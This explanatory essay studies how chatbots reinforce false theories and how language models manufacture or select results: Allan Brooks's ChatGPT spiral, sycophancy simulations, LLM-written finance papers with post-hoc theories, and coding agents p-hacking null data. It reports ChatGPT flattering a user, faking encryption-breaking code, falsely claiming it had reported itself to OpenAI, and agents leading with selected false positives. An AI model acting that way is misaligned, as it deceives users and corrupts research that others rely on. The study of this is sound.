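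The best-documented case is Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. Brooks gave his chat history to The New York Times, which published an investigation in August 2025 that DT Next also ran as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. The history covers 300 hours over 21 days, in which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

### Chronoarithmics

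On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". The conversation soon produced a theory in which numbers are not fixed but "emerge" over time. According to Futurism, "temporal math" was already taken, so they named the theory "chronoarithmics" for its "strong, clear identity". ChatGPT said the theory could help with logistics, cryptography, astronomy and quantum physics, and later with talking to animals and building a levitation machine.

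Brooks, who had not finished high school, was suspicious and asked for a reality check more than fifty times. ChatGPT reassured him each time. The exchanges below come from DT Next and Milton's (2026) magazine profile of Brooks, *Man vs. Machine*.

| Brooks's doubt | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| He might sound delusional | "Not even remotely crazy" |
| He had little formal education | Neither had Leonardo da Vinci |
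| The theory might exist only inside a role-play | It was real, and felt like a dream because it was so new |
| Security experts were not answering his warnings | His findings were too serious |
| His brother thought he was manic | Not everyone was ready for the discovery |

ChatGPT presented the experts' silence as a sign of the theory's importance, though one would expect silence if the theory were worthless. An excited reply would surely have counted in the theory's favour too, so no response could count against it. Adler's theory was similarly protected when the child's case did not fit it.

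Brooks eventually consulted a second chatbot, Google's Gemini. The first time, according to Milton, Gemini answered that if chronoarithmics were viable, Brooks would be a modern-day Einstein. The same could be said of any theory of everything, so the answer was no evidence for this one, but it sounded like support. Brooks later realised that his prompts had been leading, and on 24 May he opened a new chat, described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked for the odds that it was wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour Brooks pasted each chatbot's replies into the other, until ChatGPT wrote that it had all been fake.

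Even this admission was poor evidence, because Brooks wanted a confession by then and ChatGPT produced one as readily as it had produced praise. ChatGPT also wrote that it had reported itself to a human team at OpenAI, the company that makes it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the logs, knew that ChatGPT had no such function, and OpenAI confirmed this.

The Times also gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of the conversation, each with fewer than twenty messages of context, and asked for the next reply. Both replied much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation the excerpt came from. Gemini therefore reinforced the theory when given part of the existing conversation, but rejected it when asked a neutral question in a fresh chat. Brooks's first attempt suggests that a fresh chat is not enough if the question is leading.

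### How the theory escaped refutation

The trouble began with the phrase "numbers change over time," which has two meanings. It can mean that quantities such as prices change, which is true and which mathematicians have handled for centuries by writing the price as a function of time. It can also mean that the number seven itself changes, but nobody has said how one would detect that. A user and a chatbot can shift between the two, defending the theory with the first meaning and drawing grand conclusions from the second. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the Times, said that it blurred technical terms with informal readings of the same words.

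The first application has the same fault. ChatGPT suggested trying the theory on the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Under chronoarithmics, it said, the items' values and weights could change over time, which would allow new solutions. But that is a different problem, and solving it would not show progress on the original. Someone can answer almost any objection that a method does not work by redefining the problem this way.

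When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT ran simulations and reported that they had broken industry-standard encryption. This was the theory's first claim that could be proven false. According to DT Next, ChatGPT had started by writing real programs and faked success when they made little progress. Tao said that a language model asked for code to verify something will often "take the path of least resistance and just cheat". For example, it could write a program that encrypts a message, keeps the key in memory, and then uses that key to "recover" the message. The program would run without errors and print the right answer, and a user who can't read code couldn't tell it from a real attack.

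A fair test would use a message that someone else had encrypted. Milton reports that one cryptography expert sent Brooks puzzles to crack but then stopped responding. Another user in Milton's article, Joe Alary, believed he was on the way to a unified theory of physics and spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment. He learned that he had nothing only after programmers he hired saw that his files contained meaningless fragments of code.

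### Agreement is not a second opinion

Brooks treated ChatGPT's approval as a form of review. Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages and found unwavering agreement in 86% of ChatGPT's messages. Since the theory was false, this gives a rough idea of how often ChatGPT would agree with a false theory. With a true one it could at most have agreed every time, so an agreeing message can multiply the odds in the theory's favour by no more than

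P(agreement | true) / P(agreement | false) ≤ 1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16.

Fifty reassurances are not worth fifty times as much either, because they came from the same model with the same conversation to build on.

A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat saw signs of a manic episode and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Nobody can tell from a transcript whether he was unwell or whether a healthy person would have made the same error, but a milder form of it appears in ordinary people.

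Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess and how confident they were, and then got another example. Someone who guesses "increases by two" and is shown 8-10-12 will feel confirmed, although the example fits both rules. When GPT-5.1 behaved as it normally does, 5.9% of participants found the rule and average confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale. When participants got random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% found it and average confidence fell by 57 points.

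That comparison was exploratory, but the gap is large. The preregistered comparisons of discovery rates were less decisive. When the researchers told the chatbot to give examples that contradicted the participant's guess, only 14.1% of participants found the rule, and the difference from the chatbot's normal behaviour was barely significant. The task also took about five minutes, and participants didn't care much about the answer.

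Batista and Griffiths explain the result with Bayes's rule. A user sees some data d₀ and picks a hypothesis h\* that fits. An unbiased source would draw the next example d₁ from the world, but an agreeable chatbot draws it from the examples that h\* predicts. Averaged over the hypotheses users might pick and the examples they might get,

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

On average, users learn nothing from the new example. But each becomes more confident in the hypothesis they happened to pick first, because they think the example came from the real world.

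The chatbot doesn't have to say anything false for this to happen. In a simulation by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, a user is unsure which of two claims is true. In each round the chatbot sees two facts, each of which has a probability of 0.6 of pointing to the truth, and mentions one. When the user voices the false claim, an impartial chatbot mentions a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A chatbot that picks whichever true fact pleases the user can do so unless both facts point to the truth, which gives

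1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

So 64% of the facts this user hears support the false claim, and each of those multiplies the user's odds on the claim by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Twelve more facts for the claim than against it are enough to take the user from even odds to 99% confidence. Chandra and colleagues found that restricting the chatbot to true facts made such spirals rarer but did not eliminate them. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic did not eliminate them either. However, their simulated user hears only from the chatbot, whereas Brooks also had a sceptical brother, unanswered letters and a second chatbot, which got him out of his spiral.

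### A fresh model and a prediction that can fail

In September 2025 a pseudonymous writer published *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, 2025) on the LessWrong forum, with advice for people in Brooks's position. Its warning signs include having no published research in the field, a vocabulary full of words like "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent", and model output that presents the user's scepticism as a sign that the breakthrough is valid.

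The first check is to give a written summary of the idea to a leading model that has never discussed it, with memory and personalisation turned off. The user should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. With the prompt eggsyntax supplies, the user asks how valid and how new the project is, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether the project is science, art or something else, without revealing whose work it is. The user also mentions that some people have fooled themselves in this way and asks whether this is such a case. This makes a negative answer acceptable, as did the sentence that allowed models to call a number series random. A user who gets a negative answer should not take it back to the first model, which will probably explain it away.

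Readers who tried the prompt got mixed results. One tested it on an essay they had deliberately written in a crank's style, arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the essay lavishly, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1's assessment was closest to the reader's own. eggsyntax had also found Gemini too flattering and planned to stop recommending it, although a Gemini model had rescued Brooks. Nobody in the discussion measured how often the prompt passes nonsense or rejects sound work. Since models tend to judge leniently, a bad verdict from a fresh model is probably stronger evidence than a good one.

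In the second check, the user preregisters a specific, quantitative prediction and then runs the experiment. This check is stronger because it does not depend on any model's opinion. Brooks, for example, could have committed in advance to decrypting a stranger's message by a set date.

Another forum member, Charlie Steiner, called this the weakest part of the post. Scientists often work without a hypothesis, for example when they build instruments or make observational surveys. A theorist may explain existing results, or find a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the current one, and can leave the experiments to others. Steiner feared that readers would see the list of requirements as a way of shutting them out. A second critic pointed out that "There are 20 people in this classroom" is new and falsifiable but worthless as science.

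eggsyntax agreed with most of Steiner's points but kept the advice, because readers who had fooled themselves would assume that the exceptions applied to them. Many of the rejected posts eggsyntax had seen could not make a prediction of any kind. Some added together quantities with different units, such as a level of "meaningness" and the number of seconds since the Big Bang.

Steiner is right about science, and eggsyntax is probably right about these readers, but Steiner's own standard may serve both groups better. Under that standard, the author must know the current state of the field and show, in numbers, how the new idea compares with it on existing data. Chronoarithmics could not meet this standard, though a theorist can meet it without running an experiment.

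### How common this is, and whether newer models resist

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Nine of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and sometimes dismissed contrary evidence. A language model labelled the messages and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 78% of a checked sample. Because the researchers recruited people who reported harm, the study can't show how common such conversations are.

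People who receive these theories say there are a great many, but they give no counts. eggsyntax offered a "wild guess" that language models had increased the number of people who believe they have a breakthrough perhaps tenfold. Cohen (2026), announcing an AI policy for the social science preprint server SocArXiv, wrote of protecting it from "slop" without spending too long on each paper, while still helping independent researchers who want to meet scholarly standards. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, began automatically labelling AI-written posts in July, after people had posted low-effort generated text and claimed to have edited it substantially. These policies cover all machine-written text, most of which may have nothing to do with grand theories.

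Newer models seem to resist users' delusions somewhat better. *LLM Spirals of Delusion (2026)* compared GPT-4o, which produced most of the chats whose model Moore and colleagues could identify, with its successor GPT-5. Human raters described GPT-4o as reinforcing delusions and claiming to be conscious, and GPT-5 as calming the user down. One rater still complained that GPT-5 "keeps entertaining the ideas" when it could have ended the discussion. Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy in GPT-5's messages but had too few messages to compare the two models. OpenAI says it has since cut improper responses to users in mental distress by 65% to 80%, but someone who calmly presents a worthless theory may show no distress. None of this evidence covers the models of late 2026.

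Those models are also far better at real science. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of a set of unpublished physics problems that take leading specialists about a day each. A model's involvement is therefore no longer much reason to dismiss a result. 4gravitons (2026), a former physicist who is now a science journalist, looks at the sender instead. *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It’s Wrong* argues that people who read the papers in a field know which few specialists could judge their idea, so writing to a journalist suggests that they haven't read them. This is a sensible way to sort mail, though it will occasionally turn away an outsider who is right.

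Expertise does not remove the problem entirely. On 25 November 2026, a Stanford physicist posted a paper that claimed a quantum theory of gravity and credited GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief executive and president both shared it. The next day, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim replied in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), where he called the author serious but said that the paper did not come close to its goal. Its approach had stalled in the 1980s on several well-known problems, and the paper sidestepped a few of these and assumed away or ignored the rest. Oppenheim could judge it quickly because physicists already know which problems such a theory has to solve. Steiner proposed much the same standard for amateurs.

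## Hundreds of finance papers with theories added afterwards

An untested theory can also accompany a sound statistical result. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026) deliberately mass-produced examples of this in *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*. They searched company accounts for numbers that predict stock returns, then had a language model write several complete papers about each number, with a different theory in each paper. They warned that others could use the same method to "industrialize" HARKing.

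### From 31,460 signals to 380 papers

Finance researchers call such a number a signal. One example is a company's current assets, such as cash and inventories, divided by its operating earnings. To test a signal, researchers rank stocks by it, sort them into groups, and calculate what an investor would have earned by buying the group at one end and betting against the group at the other. They divide the average return by its standard error to get a t-statistic. A t-statistic above 1.96 or below -1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

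The January 2025 working paper *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2025) documents the screening in full. The requirements in the table are cumulative.

| Requirement | Signals left |
|---|---|
| All combinations of accounting items | 31,460 |
| No duplicates | 29,315 |
| At least 30 stocks, and 30 years of data running to December 2023 | 17,074 |
| Significant difference in return between the top and bottom tenths | 7,102 |
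| The same between the top and bottom fifths | 1,249 |
| The same with group boundaries taken from New York Stock Exchange companies | 808 |
| The same with larger companies counting for more | 640 |
| Still significant after adjusting for six known sources of return | 183 |
| Still significant after comparison with closely related published predictors | 96 |

If no signal predicted anything, about 854 of the 17,074 (5%) would pass the first significance test by chance. More than eight times as many passed. The later steps removed signals that worked only among very small companies or were versions of a known effect, but the significance threshold stayed at 1.96 and every step used the same historical period. A Bonferroni correction for 17,074 tests would have raised the threshold to about 4.7.

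GPT-3.5 then named the signals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three papers about each, 288 in all. Novy-Marx and Velikov wrote in a summary for a Harvard law school forum that each paper took less than a minute. The published article instead reports 95 signals, and according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote four papers about each, 380 in all, in roughly 12 hours. The extra papers therefore come from a later run with a newer model. The 96th signal seems to have gone missing earlier, because the working paper's list of generated papers has only 95 titles. The list credits them all to a fictional "I. M. Harking", and the lettering of the references skips from 2024ao to 2024aq.

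Many of the 95 signals on that list are similar. In 37 of them, the numerator is the yearly change in the company's common stock, and in another 22 it is the change in its long-term borrowing. The screening compared each signal with published predictors but not with the other signals that passed. The names hide some of this overlap. GPT-3.5 called the change in common stock divided by receivables "Inventory Adjusted Cash Flow", although it involves neither inventory nor cash flow.

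### Three theories for one result

Another signal on the list divides the change in common stock by the previous year's total assets. GPT-3.5 named it "Equity Efficiency", but it roughly measures how many new shares a company has issued. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) examined the same numerator with 65 different denominators. In every case, stocks with large increases later earned less than stocks with small ones. Between 1963 and 1980 the difference averaged 0.81% a month.

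For the 380 papers, Novy-Marx and Velikov gave the model a different theoretical starting point for each of three papers per signal and let it choose its own for the fourth. The table illustrates how the three starting points could be applied to share issues. Its explanations are invented for this comparison and do not come from the generated papers.

| Starting point | Why companies that issue many shares earn less later | What would count against it |
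|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion of information | Managers sell shares when the price is too high, and investors take months to notice | The later losses do not cluster around earnings reports and other news |
| Production | Companies raise money to invest when investors will accept a low return, and a low return follows | Companies that issue shares and leave the money in the bank do just as badly |
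| Consumption | These shares hold up when households have to cut their spending, and investors accept a low return for that protection | These shares do worse than others in recessions |

All three explanations account for the 0.81% equally well, because each starts from it. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is about 1, so the figure favours none of them. The first implies that the shares were overpriced, while the other two imply that the price was fair. Those two could both be true, since one describes the company's decision and the other the investor's. The observations in the right-hand column could distinguish the three explanations, but the screening did not test for any of those observations.

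Even a clear result would refute only one account of risk, not the general idea that some risk explains the return. Financial economists have known this since 1970. If share issuers did badly in recessions, a supporter of the consumption theory could propose a different risk. The claim that investors are being paid for risk is therefore close to unfalsifiable until someone names the risk and says how to measure it.

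The instructions for the 2025 papers did not help. They asked for three paragraphs of "hypothesis development" before the results and told the model to avoid speculation beyond the data. That is good advice for describing a finding, but a theory has to go beyond the data in hand to be testable. Novy-Marx and Velikov planned to check whether the papers' more specific claims, such as a stronger effect among small companies, matched the results. This check would test a theory only if the model had not already seen the relevant figures in the report it was working from.

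### Whether a theory helps a predictor last

Chen and colleagues started from the same 29,315 ratios as Novy-Marx and Velikov. For each published predictor, they selected every ratio with a t-statistic beyond 2 in the years the original paper covered, which gave them roughly 6,000 ratios per predictor. They scaled all the returns to 1% a month in those years and then measured the returns in later years. The published predictors kept about half of their return, and so did the ratios that a computer picked without any theory. The difference was about 0.02 percentage points a month.

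This suggests that many of the patterns in accounting data are real. Chen and colleagues also tried 3,160 strategies that no sensible theory would support, such as buying stocks whose ticker symbol starts with one letter and betting against those that start with another. Some of these also had t-statistics beyond 2, but afterwards they earned approximately nothing. Informative numbers could therefore be distinguished from noise using later data, without any theory. Changes in common stock passed this test, but their returns fell to 66% of the original from 1981 to 2004 and to 34% after that.

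Chen and colleagues also read the papers behind 173 published predictors to see how each explained its result. Of these, 34 attributed the return to risk and 105 to mispricing, meaning a mistake by investors. The remaining 34 did not choose between the two or gave no explanation. The risk-based predictors lost 66% of their return after the original sample, and the others lost 43%. Risk-based predictors ought to be the most durable, since investors can learn from a mistake but should go on demanding payment for a risk. The standard error on the gap is about 15 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that the risk-based predictors did worse, but much stronger evidence that a risk theory does not protect a predictor from decay. One of the predictors without a theory was company size, whose discoverer wrote in 1981 that it was "not at all clear why it exists". As a group, the predictors without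 a theory did slightly better than the computer-picked ratios.

Investors who read about a predictor may trade on it until the profit shrinks, so a fall in return does not prove that the original finding was partly noise. The theories in the study come from finance papers published from 1973 to 2016. Many of the researchers may have written their theories after seeing the results, so the comparison provides little evidence about theories fixed in advance.

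### Whether human researchers do any better

Novy-Marx and Velikov acknowledge an obvious objection to their own warning, which is that people already came up with theories after seeing the evidence. Newton, according to legend, saw the apple fall before he had a theory of gravity. In finance, referees and editors often insist that a paper about an interesting pattern include an "economic story", even when other people would be better placed to explain it. The evidence from Chen and colleagues strengthens this objection. If published theories did so little to identify the predictors that would last, requiring a theory was hardly a good filter even before language models.

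But Newton's theory also explained the tides and the motion of the planets, which an account written only to explain the apple's fall would not have done. Novy-Marx and Velikov therefore recommend judging an economic story partly by the new predictions it makes beyond the finding it was meant to explain, which is the right standard whether a person or a model wrote the story.

The warning about volume is more convincing. A human author usually defends one theory, and colleagues can question it at seminars. Someone with this pipeline can produce four with almost no effort and submit whichever a journal is likely to prefer, while each referee still needs hours to read a paper. Citations are also easy to inflate. Each of the 2025 papers cited Novy-Marx at least three times and Velikov at least four, so one version of each of the 96 papers would have given Novy-Marx at least 288 extra citations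 and Velikov at least 384. Some of the other references were to papers that do not exist.

A model can also generate its theory before the test. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, built an agent that proposes a signal, a mechanism and the direction of the effect before it sees the result. Of 280 proposals, 159 were significant in the predicted direction. Only 38 of those added anything after accounting for the others, and between six and nine passed the strictest tests, which included corrections for multiple testing.

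The agent used each round of results to plan the next. The share of significant proposals rose from 44% in the first round to 78% in the sixth, but all the rounds used the same historical data, and Liu and colleagues accept that this makes the search in-sample. In one case the agent made a risky prediction, that companies with more profit per dollar of research spending would earn higher returns, but the result was strongly in the opposite direction. The agent then decided that the intensity of research spending mattered more and built a signal that worked. It proposed this second theory before testing it, but it had already learned from the same data which way the effect ran. By Lakatos's rule, the second theory must still succeed on data the agent had not used.

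### Reversing the sign and holding back data

In the finance pipeline, nobody had to predict the direction of an effect. When a signal's sign needed flipping, the naming prompt instructed the model to use the negative of the computed value. As with the chess result, an easy check is to reverse the direction of the returns in the report and ask the model for a theory.

The explanations for share issues all adapt easily to the opposite result. If companies that issued many shares had earned higher returns, the slow diffusion explanation could be that investors were slow to appreciate the projects the money paid for. A production theory could be that these companies invested even though investors demanded a high return, and a consumption theory could be that they were young companies that suffer most in recessions.

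In a stricter test, the model would write a paper for each direction, and finance experts who do not know the true direction would pick the paper that matches the data. If they were right only half the time, the theories would not have helped them identify the true direction. The 2025 working paper includes no such test. The test would work best with obscure signals, because many experts, and probably the models too, already know that share issues, for example, tend to precede low returns.

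Holding back later data tests the pattern more directly, and Novy-Marx and Velikov call for more of it. Their own screening used data up to the end of 2023 and left nothing aside. Waiting for new data is slow because returns are so noisy. Chen and colleagues put the typical monthly volatility of these strategies at 3.5%, so an average over five years has a standard error of

3.5 / √60 ≈ 0.45 percentage points.

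If a predictor's return fell from 1% to 0.5% a month, its expected return would be barely one standard error above zero after five years and would take 196 months, or more than 16 years, to reach two. Chen and colleagues could draw conclusions sooner because they pooled many predictors. Researchers can also set aside the most recent years of existing data, but a language model may have read about those years in training, so only data from after its training are certain to be new to it.

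Later data can test the theories only where they make different predictions. The slow-diffusion account of share issues predicts that the effect will shrink as information spreads faster, which fits the drop to 34% after 2004. A supporter of a risk theory can answer that the risk has also declined. That answer would have some value if the supporter had said beforehand how to measure the risk and that measure had fallen.

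## Coding agents analysing data with no real effect

In the finance pipeline, a fixed script found the results and the language model only wrote the theories. A coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, write and run code, and look at the output, also searches for the results and decides which analysis to report. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested how often such agents report a significant effect in data with no real effect, and devised a way to correct their p-values. They cite a survey from early 2026 in which 39% of economists said they regularly used coding agents.

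### A trial in which nothing worked

The researchers simulated a randomised trial of an invented employment programme. Each dataset had 2,000 participants at four sites, half of whom were randomly given a place on the programme. It recorded nine outcomes at six and twelve months, including employment, earnings, food insecurity and psychological distress. The equations that generated the outcomes did not include the programme, so every true effect was zero.

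Each agent received 100 of these datasets, one at a time, with a codebook that set the basic method as a regression of some outcome on programme membership. The prompt asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. It invited the agent to compare outcomes, follow-up points and groups of participants, and told it to discuss how exploratory the finding was. An agent that picked its test before seeing the data would have reported a significant result in about five of the 100 datasets.

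| Agent | Reports whose main finding had p ≤ 0.05 | Share of those whose opening gave no concrete reason for doubt | Tests the agent said it had run (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 85% | 90 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 70% | 312 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 31% | 342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 35% | 378 |

The tests themselves were sound. In a related version of the trial, the researchers ran Luna's programs unchanged on new datasets with no effect and got significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The false positives therefore came from the choice of test. Nine outcomes at two follow-ups allow 18 tests on the full sample. If these were independent, at least one would be significant 60% of the time, and with 90 independent tests this rises to 99%. Opus, which counted the most tests, must nearly always have had a significant result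 available, so it probably passed over many of them.

The last two columns cover only the reports with a significant main finding. For the third column, another model read the first 800 characters of each report with the statistics hidden. Together, the second and third columns imply that about 83% of all Luna's reports led with a false positive and gave no concrete reason in the opening to doubt it, compared with about 62% for Sol, 23% for Sonnet and 19% for Opus. These combined figures are a better guide to how many readers would be misled. The prompt asked for a finding, and an agent that supplies one but immediately says it is probably chance has done little harm, although anyone who copies only the p-value into a paper will still be reporting a false positive.

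### Deriving a correction

If there is no effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability that it is at most u is simply u. This stops being true once an agent prefers to report an analysis on datasets where the analysis looks good. What the reader needs is the probability of such a small p-value among the datasets on which the agent reports this analysis. Writing Q for the event that the agent reports it, Bayes's rule gives

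P(p ≤ u | Q) = P(p ≤ u) × P(Q | p ≤ u) / P(Q) = u × λ(u),

where

λ(u) = P(Q | p ≤ u) / P(Q).

The multiplier λ compares how often the agent selects the analysis on favourable datasets with how often it selects it overall. Substituting the reported p-value for u gives the correction:

corrected p = p × λ(p).

If the agent's choice of analysis does not depend on the result, λ is 1 and the p-value does not change. If the agent selects the analysis three times as often on favourable data as it does overall, λ is 3 and a p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.06.

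Suppose an agent chooses between two analyses and reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the p-value of that first analysis. It will almost certainly report a p-value of 0.01, and will report one of 0.9 only a tenth of the time. Over all datasets, it selects the first analysis with probability

∫₀¹ (1 − t) dt = 1/2.

Among datasets where the p-value is at most u, the average of 1 − t is 1 − u/2. Therefore

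λ(u) = (1 − u/2) / (1/2) = 2 − u,

and the corrected p-value is p(2 − p) = 2p − p². At p = 0.05 this equals 0.1 − 0.0025 = 0.0975. When this agent reports the first analysis, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 9.75% of the time, although the agent has only a mild preference for good results.

A stronger preference among more outcomes does more damage. Suppose there are six independent outcomes, and a selection rule reports the smallest of the six p-values with probability 0.8 and a random one with probability 0.2. The smallest exceeds u only if all six do, which has probability (1 − u)⁶. So the probability that the reported p-value is at most u is

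0.2u + 0.8[1 − (1 − u)⁶].

At u = 0.05 this is 0.010 + 0.212 = 0.222, so about 22% of the reported results are false positives and λ is about 4.4. A result needs a reported p-value of about 0.010 to have a corrected p-value of 0.05. A Bonferroni correction for six tests is slightly stricter, with a threshold of 0.0083, because it also covers a rule that always reports the smallest of the six p-values.

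### Replaying the agent

Nobody can write down the selection rule of a real agent. But researchers can reset an agent, which they cannot do with a colleague, and see what it would have reported on different data. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw many random subsamples from the data, for example 200 of the 2,000 participants. No participant may appear twice in a subsample, because an agent could notice duplicates and behave differently.
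2. Run the agent's original code on every subsample. Call a subsample favourable if the p-value is at or below the one the agent first reported, and unfavourable otherwise.
3. Replay the agent on subsamples of both kinds, from the original prompt and with no memory of the first run.
4. Ask each replay to state the statistical model and null hypothesis it used. Then show it the original agent's statement and ask whether the two match, ignoring differences in wording or code.
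5. Calculate λ from the share of matches among favourable subsamples (a₁) and among unfavourable ones (a₀):

λ = a₁ / [p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀].

The denominator is the overall rate of selection, since a fraction p of all datasets would be favourable if there were no effect. The researchers also had to update the sample sizes in the codebook, because agents in early attempts noticed that these did not match the data and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two.

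They tried the method on the data from a famous study of the minimum wage. In 1992, David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify, Luna reported that the rise had increased employment by 2.97 full-time equivalents per restaurant, with p = 0.025. Its replays chose the same analysis on 143 of 1,135 favourable subsamples (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones (7.2%). So

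λ = 0.126 / (0.025 × 0.126 + 0.975 × 0.072) ≈ 1.72,

and the corrected p-value is 0.025 × 1.72 ≈ 0.043. A limited number of replays leaves some uncertainty in λ, and the upper confidence limit for the corrected p-value is 0.052. The result is now borderline.

In the simulated trial, the selection was far stronger. Luna's replays chose the original analysis on 10.1% of favourable subsamples and only 0.31% of unfavourable ones. The median λ was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.02 into 0.38. Gunsilius and colleagues count a result as significant only if the upper confidence limit of its corrected p-value is below 0.05. With 640 replays per analysis, this reduced Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%. For 19 of the 99 analyses, no replay chose the original again, so the method produces no estimate and treats the result as not significant. This convention is safe but gives the researcher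 little information about the finding.

The correction also worked on less artificial data, from three published economics studies on a workplace wellness programme, financial information for mothers, and ethical shopping. The researchers shuffled the treatment in the first two and invented one for the third, so any apparent effect had to be due to chance. Luna reported a significant finding in 97.1% of 102 such datasets, and the finding remained significant after correction in 5.9% of them.

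### What the correction costs and assumes

The method takes a lot of computation, since 640 replays for each of 99 analyses add up to more than 63,000 agent runs. It also misses real effects. When the researchers built in a programme effect that raised employment after twelve months by 6.2 percentage points, a test of that outcome fixed in advance detected it 78.8% of the time, while the replay test gave a significant result only 49.5% of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 99.0% and 87.9%.

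Some of this loss comes from the agent's choices, not the correction. With the smaller effect, Luna chose an outcome that the programme did not affect in 12 of 99 datasets, and its analyses were significant on new data 67.9% of the time. With only 240 replays per analysis here, the false-positive rate in the null trial was 2.0%, so the test was also stricter than necessary. More replays would probably recover some of the lost power. Still, a researcher who can run a second trial of the same size should test the agent's analysis on the new data. The replay correction is most useful for data that nobody can collect again, such as the restaurant survey.

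A further condition, which the researchers call "trust your agent", is that the code computes the p-value correctly and that the agent describes its analysis truthfully, without confabulating, and judges matches correctly. Even a few false matches matter, because genuine matches on unfavourable data are rare. With the overall match rates from the simulated trial and a reported p-value of 0.02, λ is about 20. If 1% of the replays that chose something else wrongly declared a match, the estimate of λ would fall to about 7. For the restaurant data, a stronger model checked the matches, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

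The agent must also be about as selective on small subsamples as on the full data. This could fail if the full data contain a real effect on some other outcome that the agent pursues, while the subsamples are too small to show it. Finally, the researcher must write the prompt without looking at the data and not change it afterwards. Someone who reads the first report and asks the agent to try another angle adds a selection step that replaying the agent cannot measure. Many people use these tools this way, so the correction will often account for only part of the selection.

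### Sound analyses, selected by their results

A reviewer reading one of these reports would rarely find a mistake. GPT-6.1-Sol judged 98.5% of Luna's replayed analyses of the restaurant data methodologically sound. But the choice of method varied with the results. An analyst could measure employment in four common ways, and could either adjust for differences between restaurant chains or not. The replays used each of these options at least twice as often, and in one case 12.6 times as often, when it gave the smallest p-value. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from the analyst's refusal to let anything except the evidence shape the conclusion. Checking the method of a single analysis tests only the analyst's ability.

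Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently on the restaurant data. It chose the same analysis about 90% of the time on both favourable and unfavourable subsamples, which gives a λ of 1.00. In 97% of replays it declined to lead with the most compelling result. In its original run it wrote that choosing the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Sonnet mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of its replays, so its training data may have included their choice of analysis, but disguising the data raised λ only to 1.01. The same model led with a significant finding in 74% of the null trials, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

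### Why the agents' own corrections fall short

Agents often notice the multiple-testing problem themselves. In the null trials, Sol and Sonnet applied some correction to every significant main finding, Opus to 96% of them and Luna to 58%. However, the p-value they submitted for the main finding was never the corrected one, and they included the corrected value in the opening of the report in only 7% to 25% of these cases.

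The agents' corrections also use the wrong number of tests. A Bonferroni correction, or the slightly less strict Holm version that the agents often used, needs a list of tests fixed before seeing the data, and that list must include every analysis the agent would have reported on other data. Agents count the tests they happened to run, which is the mistake Gelman and Loken described in human researchers. On the restaurant data, Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, it counted between 6 and 194 tests, and at least a quarter of its replays reported an analysis that was not among the original 26. The replay correction gives 0.053 for the same finding.

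Even with a complete list of analyses, the Bonferroni correction applies the same penalty to each one. That penalty is too large for an analysis the agent would have reported whatever the result, and can be too small for one it reports only when the result is significant.

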